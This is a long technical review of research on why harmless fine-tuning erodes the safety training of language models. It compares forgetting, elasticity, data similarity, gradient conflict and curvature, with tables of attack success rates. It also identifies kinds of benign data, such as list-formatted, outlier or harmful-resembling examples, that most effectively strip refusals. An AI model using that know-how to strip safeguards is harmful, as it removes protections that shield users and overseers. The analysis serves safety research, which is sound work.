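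Despite its name, the rebound force does not point toward the pretrained state, because its formula contains the model's current probabilities but not its earlier ones. In the example with one refusal opening and no driving force, the rebound force disappears only when *s* has fallen to about 1%, whatever the pretrained model's refusal rate was. The full formula also includes how strongly training on one text changes the model's predictions on another. The same kind of overlap determines interference in small networks, so the rebound force looks more like part of ordinary forgetting than an alternative to it.

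Another experiment in the paper shows that a model can return to its old behavior without returning to its old state. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on safe responses, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back where it began. In one run, the average log-probability of a token in the safe responses was −1.38 before any safety training. After the reversal it was between −1.15 and −1.04, and was higher after longer safety training. It did not return to its starting value in any of three repetitions, or in similar experiments on movie reviews and bad advice. Models with more of the original training also relearned it faster. Elasticity could explain the change in behavior, but not these lasting effects of the original training.

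### Examples with large gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* applies the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. An example's gradient shows how to change the weights to fit that example, and a larger gradient means a larger change. The researchers hypothesized that examples with large gradients are the ones that undo safety training.

They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen in one of three ways: those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random sample. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench and the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model's outputs from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. Before fine-tuning, ASR was 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

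| Model and examples | ASR (%) | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: largest gradients | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen: random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen: median gradients | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama: largest gradients | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama: random | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama: median gradients | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both families, the least safe model was also the closest to its pretrained version. But the study does not report how far the aligned models were from the pretrained ones before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the examples with large gradients moved the models back or the other examples moved them further away.

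The examples with large gradients were mostly classification and short factual questions. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median, and the model's error per token was more than twice as large. Aligned models tend to write long answers, so learning to give short ones takes a large change. Ordinary forgetting also predicts more damage from examples with large errors. Shorter answers might make a model's outputs resemble a pretrained model's just because of their style.

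The researchers also compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In each part of the model, they included only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. In Llama's last layer, even the clearest comparison in the expected direction was weaker. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The sign is also a problem, because training moves weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Under the paper's definitions, a positive similarity therefore means a step away from the pretrained weights.

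Limiting the size of gradients did not help much. In a longer test with four tasks in a row, it lowered Qwen2.5's average ASR from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples near the median lowered it to 10.2%. The researchers conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. But they used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales gradients, so limiting them may have done little to shrink the updates.

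### One very large earlier task

A return to pretrained behavior could be a form of forgetting. Safety training changes how a model responds to requests it could already answer in some way. If later training gradually undoes those changes, much of what remains will come from pretraining, an earlier and far larger task. In the two-weight example of interference, by contrast, there was no older answer to return to, so the damaged answer was simply wrong.

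If the loss of safety training is ordinary forgetting, it depends on the new examples and how much they overlap with the old behavior. If it comes from elasticity, almost any new data should let the model move back toward its pretrained state, and the pull in that direction should be stronger when the pretraining set is larger.

One result against a general pull comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two datasets with the same insecure code as answers. In only one of them does the user give a legitimate reason for wanting the code, such as testing a security scanner. Earlier researchers had found that only the dataset without such a reason made models broadly misaligned. A simple pull toward the pretrained state should have appeared with both.

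Elasticity should preserve safety behavior learned during pretraining. But when Li and colleagues taught a model to label unsafe text during pretraining, it still lost some of its safety under benign fine-tuning once they removed its two aids.

As the movie-review experiments suggest, elasticity should also affect any behavior that a model learns late from a small dataset, not only safety. Even if the elasticity hypothesis is correct, refusals would be fragile for the same reason as other such behaviors.

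### Measuring a return

Further training pulls models back toward their pretrained state if models whose safety training has eroded resemble the pretrained model more than random drift would predict. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random step is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. If an aligned model's weights are 10 units from the pretrained ones and fine-tuning moves them 3 units, a random step would leave them √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4, units away, while a step straight back would leave them 7 units away. A clear drop below 10 would therefore suggest some return toward the pretrained weights.

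Comparing models' outputs is more relevant to behavior than comparing their weights, but it requires a different control. Pretrained models often spread probability over more tokens than aligned models do, so almost any damage that makes a model less certain could make its outputs look more like a pretrained model's. Researchers would need to compare the fine-tuned model with copies of the aligned model damaged in other ways, such as by random weight changes, until their attack success rates matched the fine-tuned model's.

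Random drift is a poor explanation for the erosion of safety training, but a non-random change need not move the model back toward its pretrained state. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* points out that random overlap should cause a smooth, gradual decline, and cites an experiment in which changing a chosen 3% of the weights destroyed safety while changing a random 3% had little effect.

Giordani compared the outputs of a pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its aligned version, and the aligned version after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pretrained and fine-tuned models gave similar probabilities to a harmful response, while the aligned model gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", both also spread their predictions over more words than the aligned model did. Giordani interprets this as a return to pretrained behavior, but the comparison did not include a model damaged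 in another way, so the results could equally reflect a general loss of certainty.

Measurements of model weights, however, suggest that fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse safety training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured a "safety direction", the change in Qwen3-8B's weights produced by extra safety training, and two "danger directions", the changes produced by training on harmful answers. As they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along both danger directions but hardly at all along the safety direction. If fine-tuning simply reversed safety training, the weights should have moved backward along the safety direction. But extra safety training may not change the weights in the same direction as the original safety training did. The danger directions and the Dolly changes also both came from supervised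 fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from preference training, so the shared training method may explain part of the match between the Dolly changes and the danger directions.

No published study appears to have made the full comparison. The study of large gradients comes closest because it measured distances to both the pretrained and the aligned model. A full comparison would also need the distance between those two models and a control with matched damage.

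## Does similar data erode safety more?

In most experiments on this question, harmless fine-tuning data damage safety more when they resemble the safety training data or known harmful examples. The difference is sometimes small, and researchers define "similar" in several ways. In research on ordinary forgetting, performance on an old task often drops most when the new task is moderately similar to it, and less when the two are nearly identical or have little in common. If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, it should follow the same pattern.

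### Why forgetting peaks in the middle

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found this peak in image classifiers after two experiments gave seemingly conflicting results. In the first, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of animal or two kinds of object, then learned a second pair. It forgot less when both pairs were animals or both were objects. In the second, a network learned four categories, two of animals and two of objects, and then a new pair. This time, it forgot more about the old categories that resembled the new pair than about the others.

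Their explanation is that similarity depends on both the images and how the network represents them. A network trained only on animals has not learned to represent animals and objects differently, so it represents every new task as fairly similar to the old one, and the less similar task causes more forgetting. A network trained on both represents them differently, so learning about trucks barely affects its performance on cats. To check this, the researchers blended a dissimilar second task with the first in varying proportions, and found that forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

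They also analyzed a simplified network whose internal features stay fixed after the first task, so that only the last layer changes. How much its output for an old image can change depends on how much the features of the old and new images overlap and how large the error on the new images is. Very different tasks use different features, so the overlap is close to zero. Very similar tasks share features but also share answers, so there is little error to correct. Tasks between these extremes have enough overlap and enough error to cause damage.

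Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reproduced the peak in an experiment where they could control the similarity exactly. They trained a small "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. The student forgot the first teacher most when the two teachers' features were partly related. The researchers suggest that the student can use separate units for unrelated teachers, but that this is harder when the teachers are partly related.

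They then separated two ways tasks can be similar. Tasks can share the features a network extracts from its input, or the readout that turns those features into an answer. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into high and low can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. When they held one kind of similarity fixed and varied the other, forgetting was usually still greatest at intermediate similarity.

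### The angle between two tasks

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this result for models that multiply each input by a weight and add the results. They describe similarity as an angle, which is 0° when the inputs of two tasks point in the same direction and 90° when they don't overlap. They assume that one set of weights solves both tasks and that training on each task continues until no error remains.

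Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the weights (1, 1) would solve both tasks. The old task's input is (1, 0), so the right answer is 1, and learning it gives the weights (1, 0). The new input has length 1 and lies at an angle *θ* from the old one, which makes it (cos *θ*, sin *θ*). The right answer is cos *θ* + sin *θ*, but the model outputs only cos *θ*, so its error is sin *θ*. The overlap between the two inputs is cos *θ*. Correcting the error therefore changes the old answer by sin *θ* × cos *θ*:

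| Angle | Error on new task | Overlap | Old answer after training (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Error and overlap also determined the damage in the simplified network with fixed features. As the tasks become less similar, the error grows and the overlap shrinks, so their product is largest at intermediate similarity.

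Tasks with many examples have several angles between them. Evron and colleagues show that a model is certain to forget nothing, whatever the right answers are, only if every angle is 0° or 90°. After one pass through both tasks, forgetting can be worst at an angle of 45°. If training keeps alternating between the tasks, the worst angle is smaller, about 13° after ten rounds. Someone who fine-tunes an aligned model usually doesn't return to the safety data, so the one-pass result is the relevant one.

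Identical tasks are harmless here only because their answers don't contradict each other. Lee and colleagues also ruled out contradictions by giving the student a separate output for each task. A language model uses the same outputs for every task, so training it on a request that closely resembles an old one but requires a different response could do the most damage.

In language models, the link between similarity and ordinary forgetting is much less clear. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo-1B on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much worse it became at predicting passages from its pretraining data. They compared the damage to each passage with several measures of its similarity to the new task, including shared words, internal representations and gradients. No correlation was larger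 than 0.1. Correlations detect steady rises and falls, so they could miss a peak at intermediate similarity, but the result isn't evidence for one. More than half of the variation fit a simple pattern in which the same passages were damaged most whatever the model learned. Some behaviors, possibly including refusal, may likewise be easily lost whatever the new task is.

### Safety data that resemble the later task

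Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, kept the later task fixed and varied the safety training before it. They started from pretrained Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models and trained them on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. The safety examples came from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts, each paired with a response from Llama-2-7B-Chat, usually a refusal.

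To measure similarity, the researchers ran all the examples through a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. They recorded its internal activity at the last token of each response, then calculated each safety example's average cosine similarity to the examples in the later task. They put the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples in a high-similarity set and the same number of the least similar in a low-similarity set. They used a random sample for comparison.

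The harmless later tasks were Alpaca's general instructions and a collection of about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the share of responses to harmful requests that a moderation model judged unsafe, in percent:

| Model and later task | High, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | Low, 1,000 | High, 5,000 | Random, 5,000 | Low, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: before | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
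| Llama-2-7B: Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2-7B: summaries | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B: before | 30.0 | 28.7 | 24.7 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2-13B: Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2-13B: summaries | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B: before | 41.7 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 32.3 | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B: Alpaca | 80.7 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
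| Gemma-2-2B: summaries | 88.3 | 84.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B: before | 21.0 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B: Alpaca | 79.0 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B: summaries | 60.7 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 |

The low-similarity version was the safest in all 16 comparisons. Its rate of unsafe responses was on average 6.6 points lower than the high-similarity version's, with gaps ranging from 1.3 to 20 points. With Llama-2-7B, it kept this advantage when the researchers mixed some safety examples into the later training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on two 100-example datasets known to damage safety, one of them openly harmful. The low-similarity version was safer than the high-similarity one in 15 of those 16 comparisons.

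But the high-similarity versions were often less safe even before the later training. Subtracting those starting differences reduces the average gap from 6.6 points to about 2.2 and reverses the direction of the gap in 6 of the 16 comparisons. This correction is rough, because the starting scores for the high- and low-similarity versions are averages over models prepared for four different later tasks. Llama-2-7B gives the cleanest comparison because its versions started almost equally safe, and its gaps were between 3.0 and 7.3 points.

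The pool is also so small that the high- and low-similarity sets of 5,000 examples must share at least 2,226, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

Models ended up safer in seven of eight comparisons when their safety training included the 2,774 examples most similar to the later task as well as the 5,000 low-similarity ones. For Llama-2-7B, the share of unsafe responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3% with the full pool and 39.7% with the low-similarity set alone. A developer with limited safety data would apparently do better to use all of it than to leave out the similar examples.

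Hsiung and colleagues conclude that high similarity makes safety training fragile. Their results fit the forgetting curve only if refusals and everyday tasks lie on its dissimilar side, where damage increases with similarity. The experiment can't show whether the damage would fall again at higher similarity. The random set mixes similar and dissimilar examples, so it doesn't test intermediate similarity. It produced the least safe model in five comparisons, all after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but these results could be noise.

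No published safety study appears to have tested for a peak at intermediate similarity. A test would need models that started equally safe and several sets of safety examples. Each set would need to cover a narrow range of similarity, and the sets together would need to cover a range wide enough to include both sides of any peak.

### Harmless data that resemble harmful data

Earlier research measured how similar fine-tuning data was to harmful examples rather than to safety training data. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless Alpaca examples whose internal representations resembled those of harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. The difference was smaller with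 Dolly, where the rate was 31.8% for the selected examples and 8.2% for a random set.

The examples that resembled harmful data for Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safety of other models more than random examples did. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for the random set. The resemblance must therefore lie partly in the texts, not only in how one model represents them.

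On school math problems, however, the relationship reversed. Fine-tuning on the examples most similar to harmful data led to an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the least similar. Gradient similarity predicted the damage more consistently across datasets, but with exceptions. Among Alpaca examples compared only with harmful ones, those with the least similar gradients led to an ASR of 53.1%, slightly above the 46.6% for the most similar. Both groups did more damage than a random sample, the opposite of what we would expect if damage peaked at intermediate similarity.

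Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, found that harmless examples can also greatly weaken safety when they are unusual. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers from either Alpaca or Dolly and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its responses from 1 to 5. The average was 3.47 for the Alpaca outliers and 3.71 for Dolly's, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. Fine-tuning on the openly harmful set produced an average of 3.55.

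Guan and colleagues reasoned that harmful data are outliers for an aligned model, so harmless outliers might push it the same way. But they found examples this damaging without comparing them with harmful data. Large errors could also explain the damage, since unusual examples require larger corrections, and in the linear model the damage depends on the error as much as on the overlap.

### Similar in what way?

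These experiments mix up at least four kinds of similarity: topic, format, internal representation and required response. A question about storing bleach safely shares a topic with a request for a poison. A cake recipe in numbered steps shares a format with instructions for a weapon. Two texts have similar internal representations if the model processes them in much the same way, whatever the reason. Two requests require the same response if the model should answer both or refuse both.

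The topic of the data seems to matter least. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random math problems raised its attack success rate to 41.0%, about three times the figure for random Alpaca examples, even though school math has little to do with crime or weapons.

The evidence that format matters is stronger. He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, leaving the requests unchanged. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that the model learns to begin with a list number where it would otherwise have begun with a refusal. If so, resemblance to harmful answers may not be the cause, since another unusual opening might displace refusals just as well.

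Similarity of internal representations is the hardest kind to interpret because it can reflect any of the other kinds. Hsiung and colleagues measured it at the end of each response, where it could depend on the response's length and style as well as on the request. Their low-similarity safety examples may also have covered a different range of harms, which would affect safety regardless of the later task.

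For the theory of forgetting, the most important distinction is between similar requests and similar responses. Training on a request that resembles a harmful one should reinforce safety training if the response is a refusal and damage it if the response is an answer. Harmless prompts that a model would at first refuse come closest to the second case. Hsiung and colleagues compared the fine-tuning task with harmful requests that receive refusals, while He and colleagues compared it with harmful requests that receive answers. High similarity was associated with more damage in both studies, even though these responses are opposites. The similarity of the requests could explain this, but neither study varied requests and responses separately.

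*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the response. The researchers fine-tuned models on Dolly requests, paired with either the original answers or answers the models had written themselves. Training on the models' own answers improved safety after one pass through the data. With more training, safety fell slightly below its starting level, but the drop was much smaller than with the original answers. The requests came from the same collection, so their topics can't explain the difference. Ordinary forgetting predicts this result, because a model makes little error on text it would have written itself.

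*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that data similarity is the wrong thing to measure and proposes an overlap score, which estimates how much of a fine-tuned model's weight change lies in directions that strongly affect its safe responses. In two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from ordinary ones when training could change all the weights. It did not clearly pick out the 100 damaging Alpaca examples chosen by the method of He and colleagues, and it showed no clear relationship with harm under LoRA. Calculating the score also requires the weight changes from fine-tuning, so it can't be used to screen a dataset before training.

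Avoiding risky examples would not be enough to protect safety. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training left an attack success rate above 52%.

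## Do conflicting gradients cause the loss, or is any change enough?

Conflicting gradients make the loss of refusals worse, but a model can lose its refusals with little or no conflict. Aligned models withstand fairly large random changes to their weights, so not just any change is enough. The loss seems to depend on how far training moves the weights in the few directions that refusals are most sensitive to. Ordinary forgetting appears to work the same way, at least in small image networks.

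### The effect of one update

The gradient of a loss shows how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and training subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. Let *g*ₙ be the gradient for the new data and *g*ₛ the gradient of the safety loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the refusals it learned to give. One update with learning rate *η* changes the weights by −*ηg*ₙ, so it changes the safety loss by about

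−*η*(*g*ₛ·*g*ₙ)

Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. If the safety and new-task gradients conflict, the safety loss rises as the model learns the new task. For example, if the safety gradient *g*ₛ is (1, 2) and the new-task gradient *g*ₙ is (3, −2), their dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, and an update on the new task with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss by about 0.01. Researchers usually divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get their cosine, which is −0.12 here.

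This estimate treats the safety loss as linear. A better one adds ½*η*²(*g*ₙᵀ*Hg*ₙ), where the matrix *H* describes the curvature of the safety loss, or how quickly its slope changes in each direction. Curvature matters most for a well-learned behavior. If the weights already minimize the safety loss, *g*ₛ is zero and no new data can conflict with it, but a step in any direction where the loss curves upward still increases it.

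### Little conflict from harmless data

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the two gradients while varying the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. It was −0.16 when all the examples were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. Taken literally, the last figure implies that harmless fine-tuning will make a model very slightly safer.

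Yet Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples can remove most of a model's refusals. This result and Yi and colleagues' near-zero cosine come from different models and kinds of training, so they don't show both effects in the same model. Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which did far less damage than full fine-tuning when Guo and colleagues tried it on 100 examples.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for safety and for the user's task conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This could be true even if the average cosine between the two gradients is close to zero. Each step uses only a few examples, so its gradient is noisy, and many steps would show a conflict by chance.

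The share of gradients that conflict can also be a misleading guide to how much safety is lost. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of training Llama-3-8B on 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 user examples, half of them harmful. When safety training came first, only 3.5% of gradients conflicted, but the model ended with a harmful score of 79.8. When the pretrained model learned from both sets together, 46.0% conflicted, but the score was only 15.7. Joint training includes safety examples throughout, which counteract changes that make the model less safe. Without them in the second stage of sequential training, even small changes of this kind can build up.

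In the sequential case, the average cosine was 0.525, which predicts that training on half-harmful data will improve safety. This prediction could be wrong because a safety loss averages over every word of a response. Training can make most of those words more likely while making the opening words of a refusal less likely.

### Training on the least conflicting examples

Guo and colleagues tested the role of conflict by choosing 100 Alpaca examples that should have had as little of it as possible. They used two ranking methods. The first, from He and colleagues, compares each example's gradient with the gradient from openly harmful data. The second is the selection method that Guan and colleagues developed to find damaging outliers. They took the lowest-ranked examples from each and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them, with these attack success rates (ASR), in percent:

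| Version of Llama | Lowest-ranked, first method | Lowest-ranked, second method | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

With the first method, avoiding conflict prevented about a third of the rise in ASR in two versions and a seventh in the other. The second method helped less, and in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the supposedly low-conflict data harmed safety more than random data did. Guo and colleagues write that both methods show the same trend, but the second method doesn't in that version. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is, but that general drift from fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

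The test is indirect, because neither method compares an example's gradient with the safety gradient itself. The lowest-ranked Alpaca examples may still conflict with safety to some degree, or may start to as the weights change.

### Random changes to the weights

If drift of any kind were enough, random changes should also remove refusals. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of four aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in proportion to the size of each layer's weights. The models stayed about as safe as before until the noise reached a certain level, and then their refusals collapsed. The paper calls the safe region a "safety basin". General ability, by contrast, was highest with no noise and declined gradually as noise increased.

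They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, but they also checked that the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing. The sudden collapse in refusals does not necessarily reflect a sudden change inside the model, since the refusal rate barely changes until the model's preference for refusing over complying has almost disappeared.

*AsFT* (2025) reports that models stay safe under much larger weight changes along the direction of their original alignment training than along a harmful direction. Anyone who attributes the loss of safety to drift therefore also has to explain why harmless training would move the weights in a damaging direction.

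### How training could find the sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers such an explanation. It assumes that the aligned model already predicts safe responses as well as possible, so the safety gradient is zero. A small weight change Δ*θ* then raises the safety loss by about

½ Δ*θ*ᵀ*F*Δ*θ*

where *F* is the Fisher information for safe responses. In other words, the damage is half the squared distance moved in each direction, multiplied by the sensitivity of that direction and added up. Moving either way along a sensitive direction does the same damage, so the sign of the dot product no longer matters.

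Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 100 sensitive directions, each with a sensitivity of 1,000, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1. If the movement is random, the expected rise in the safety loss is about 0.00000007. The rise is 0.05 if 1% of the squared distance lies in the sensitive directions, and 5 if all of it does.

The theory predicts damage when three conditions hold. Sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions. The new task's first gradient must be almost at right angles to those directions, so that training looks safe at the start. Finally, the curvature of the new task's loss must turn later updates toward them.

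A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how this turn can happen. Both weights start at 0, and safe responses depend only on *y*, with a sensitivity of 1,000. The new task's loss is −*x* + *xy*, so its gradient is (−1 + *y*, *x*). At the start the gradient is (−1, 0), and training increases *x* without changing *y*. Once *x* is positive, so is the second entry of the gradient, and training pushes *y* below zero. After a short training time *t* (the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates), *x* is about *t* and *y* is about −*t*²/2. The safety loss has then risen by 500*y*², or about 125*t*⁴. Doubling *t* from 0.1 to 0.2 makes this rise 16 times as large, from 0.0125 to 0.2.

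The paper's main result is a lower bound on the damage that grows with the fourth power of training time early in training, so doubling the time multiplies the minimum damage by 16. If the first gradient already overlapped with the sensitive directions, the damage would grow with the square of the time, and doubling the time would multiply it by only 4. A fourth-power curve stays flat for longer and then climbs more steeply, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden failure.

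### Problems with the fourth-power law

The published proof doesn't fully establish the law, because it leaves an error term that can be as large as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. The two-weight example avoids this only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Even a slight initial overlap with the sensitive directions would also dominate at first, so the law could hold only after that early period and before the approximations break down.

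Real models also may not minimize the safety loss. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured the curvature of the loss in small image networks after training on a task. In a network that had only half learned the task, the strongest downward curvature was 15% as large as the strongest upward curvature, compared with 5% to 7% in the other networks. Downward curvature means that the weights are not at a minimum, which suggests that a weakly learned behavior may still have a gradient for new data to conflict with. However, the half-trained network also had a different design from the others.

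The theory's biggest gap is its third condition. The term *xy* builds the coupling into the two-weight example, but the theory does not explain why learning to summarize conversations would involve the few directions that refusals depend on, when there are billions of others. The researchers did not measure the coupling because the calculation requires too much computation for language models.

The researchers measured sensitivity in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using gradients from 100 safe responses, and found that a few directions dominated in every layer. But 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions, and the researchers did not report the same measurement for another skill. They calculated an overlap score after fine-tuning, which can test whether movement in those directions is associated with harm, but not how the movement began or whether the damage grows with *t*⁴. To test those,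 they would need to record the safety loss at many points early in training.

Some of the fine-tuning the paper tested did not make the models more harmful, although the paper states that all of it did and calls the damage inevitable under its three conditions. Llama's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either conversation summaries or 100 math problems. Full fine-tuning raised it to 1.77 on the summaries and 1.38 on the math problems.

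### Flat at first, then sharp

Guo and colleagues also measured Fisher information, but found a different pattern. They compared 100 harmful requests paired with refusals to 100 science questions. Before any extra training, the most sensitive direction accounted on average for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Both behaviors therefore depended on few directions, and this concentration was stronger for refusals.

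Extra safety training reduced the peak sensitivity of refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then reduced it further in the middle layers. The 11.2-fold rise mentioned earlier (against 1.2-fold for science questions) occurred only in part of the last layer.

In both accounts a few directions matter most, but the accounts differ on when the model becomes fragile. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that an aligned model already sits in a narrow valley, and that the curvature of the new task's loss steers it into the walls. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training widens the valley and benign fine-tuning makes part of it steep again. The first theory allows the sensitive directions to change during training, but only as a minor correction, and an elevenfold rise is too large for that.

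The measured flatness does not predict how well refusals survive. If the quadratic formula held throughout fine-tuning, the same change in weights would do a hundredth as much damage to a model that was a hundred times less sensitive. But the version of Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples still lost most of its refusals. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the formula to apply.

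The measurement may also be misleading. Guo and colleagues calculated sensitivity from gradients on fixed refusals from the larger set of extra safety examples. These gradients shrink as a model learns to predict the refusals and grow when it stops predicting them. If the first word of a refusal has probability *p*, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − *p*. When *p* falls from 98% to 12%, the square of this gradient grows almost 2,000 times, even if the weights affect the logit as before. The flattening and later sharpening could therefore be partly an effect of gaining and losing refusals rather than a cause. This can't explain everything, since the middle layers became flatter while the refusals disappeared. But Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity only before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the sharpening or the loss of refusals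 came first.

An experiment with ASAM, a training method that favors weights at which small changes have little effect on the new task's loss, gives some evidence that curvature matters. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Qwen model had an attack success rate of 32.7% with ASAM, compared with 63.6% with standard fine-tuning. For Llama, the rates were 63.3% and 75.4%. ASAM also preserved more general knowledge in both models, so its benefit was not specific to refusals.

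### Sensitive directions in ordinary forgetting

Ordinary forgetting presents the same puzzle. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained small networks on one task and then another. Nearly 10% of the new task's update lay in the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive, more than 150 times the share expected by chance. This happened even when the old task was image classification and the new one was sentiment analysis. The updates did roughly a thousand times as much damage to the old task as random changes of the same size.

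Gradient conflict explained little of this forgetting. Estimates based on the dot product of the gradients were far too small, and some predicted that the old task would improve. Estimates that included curvature captured the early rise in the old task's loss but were too low later.

The researchers attribute the overlap to the weights left by the old task. The gradient for one layer depends on the earlier layers, which carry the new examples forward, and the later layers, which carry the errors back. Those same layers determine which changes to its weights the old task is sensitive to. After training on the old task, they respond strongly to only a few patterns, so the new gradients and the changes the old task is sensitive to are confined to the same small part of the space of possible changes. A network with only one layer has no other layers to create this overlap.

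For a simplified network that only multiplies and adds, they show that the first update is at least about *Lw*/(2*r*) times as damaging to the old task as a random change of the same size. Here *L* is the number of layers (at least 2), *w* is their width, and *r* is roughly the number of patterns the old task depends on. With three layers of width 784 and ten patterns, the lower bound is about 118 times.

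This mechanism could explain why harmless training moves the weights in the directions that refusals depend on, which *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* does not explain. But it conflicts with that theory's second condition, because the overlap was already present at the first update. If the same is true of language models, a gradient can have almost no conflict with safety and still move the weights in sensitive directions from the start. Bending would then be unnecessary, and doubling the training time would at first multiply the damage by about 4 instead of 16. Bending might still add to the damage, since the overlap increased early in training in the case where both tasks used images.

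The derivation covers only the first update, in networks much simpler than a language model, and assumes that the new data are a randomly rotated copy of the old. The experiments used small networks and gave them a new output layer for each task, whereas a language model keeps the same one.

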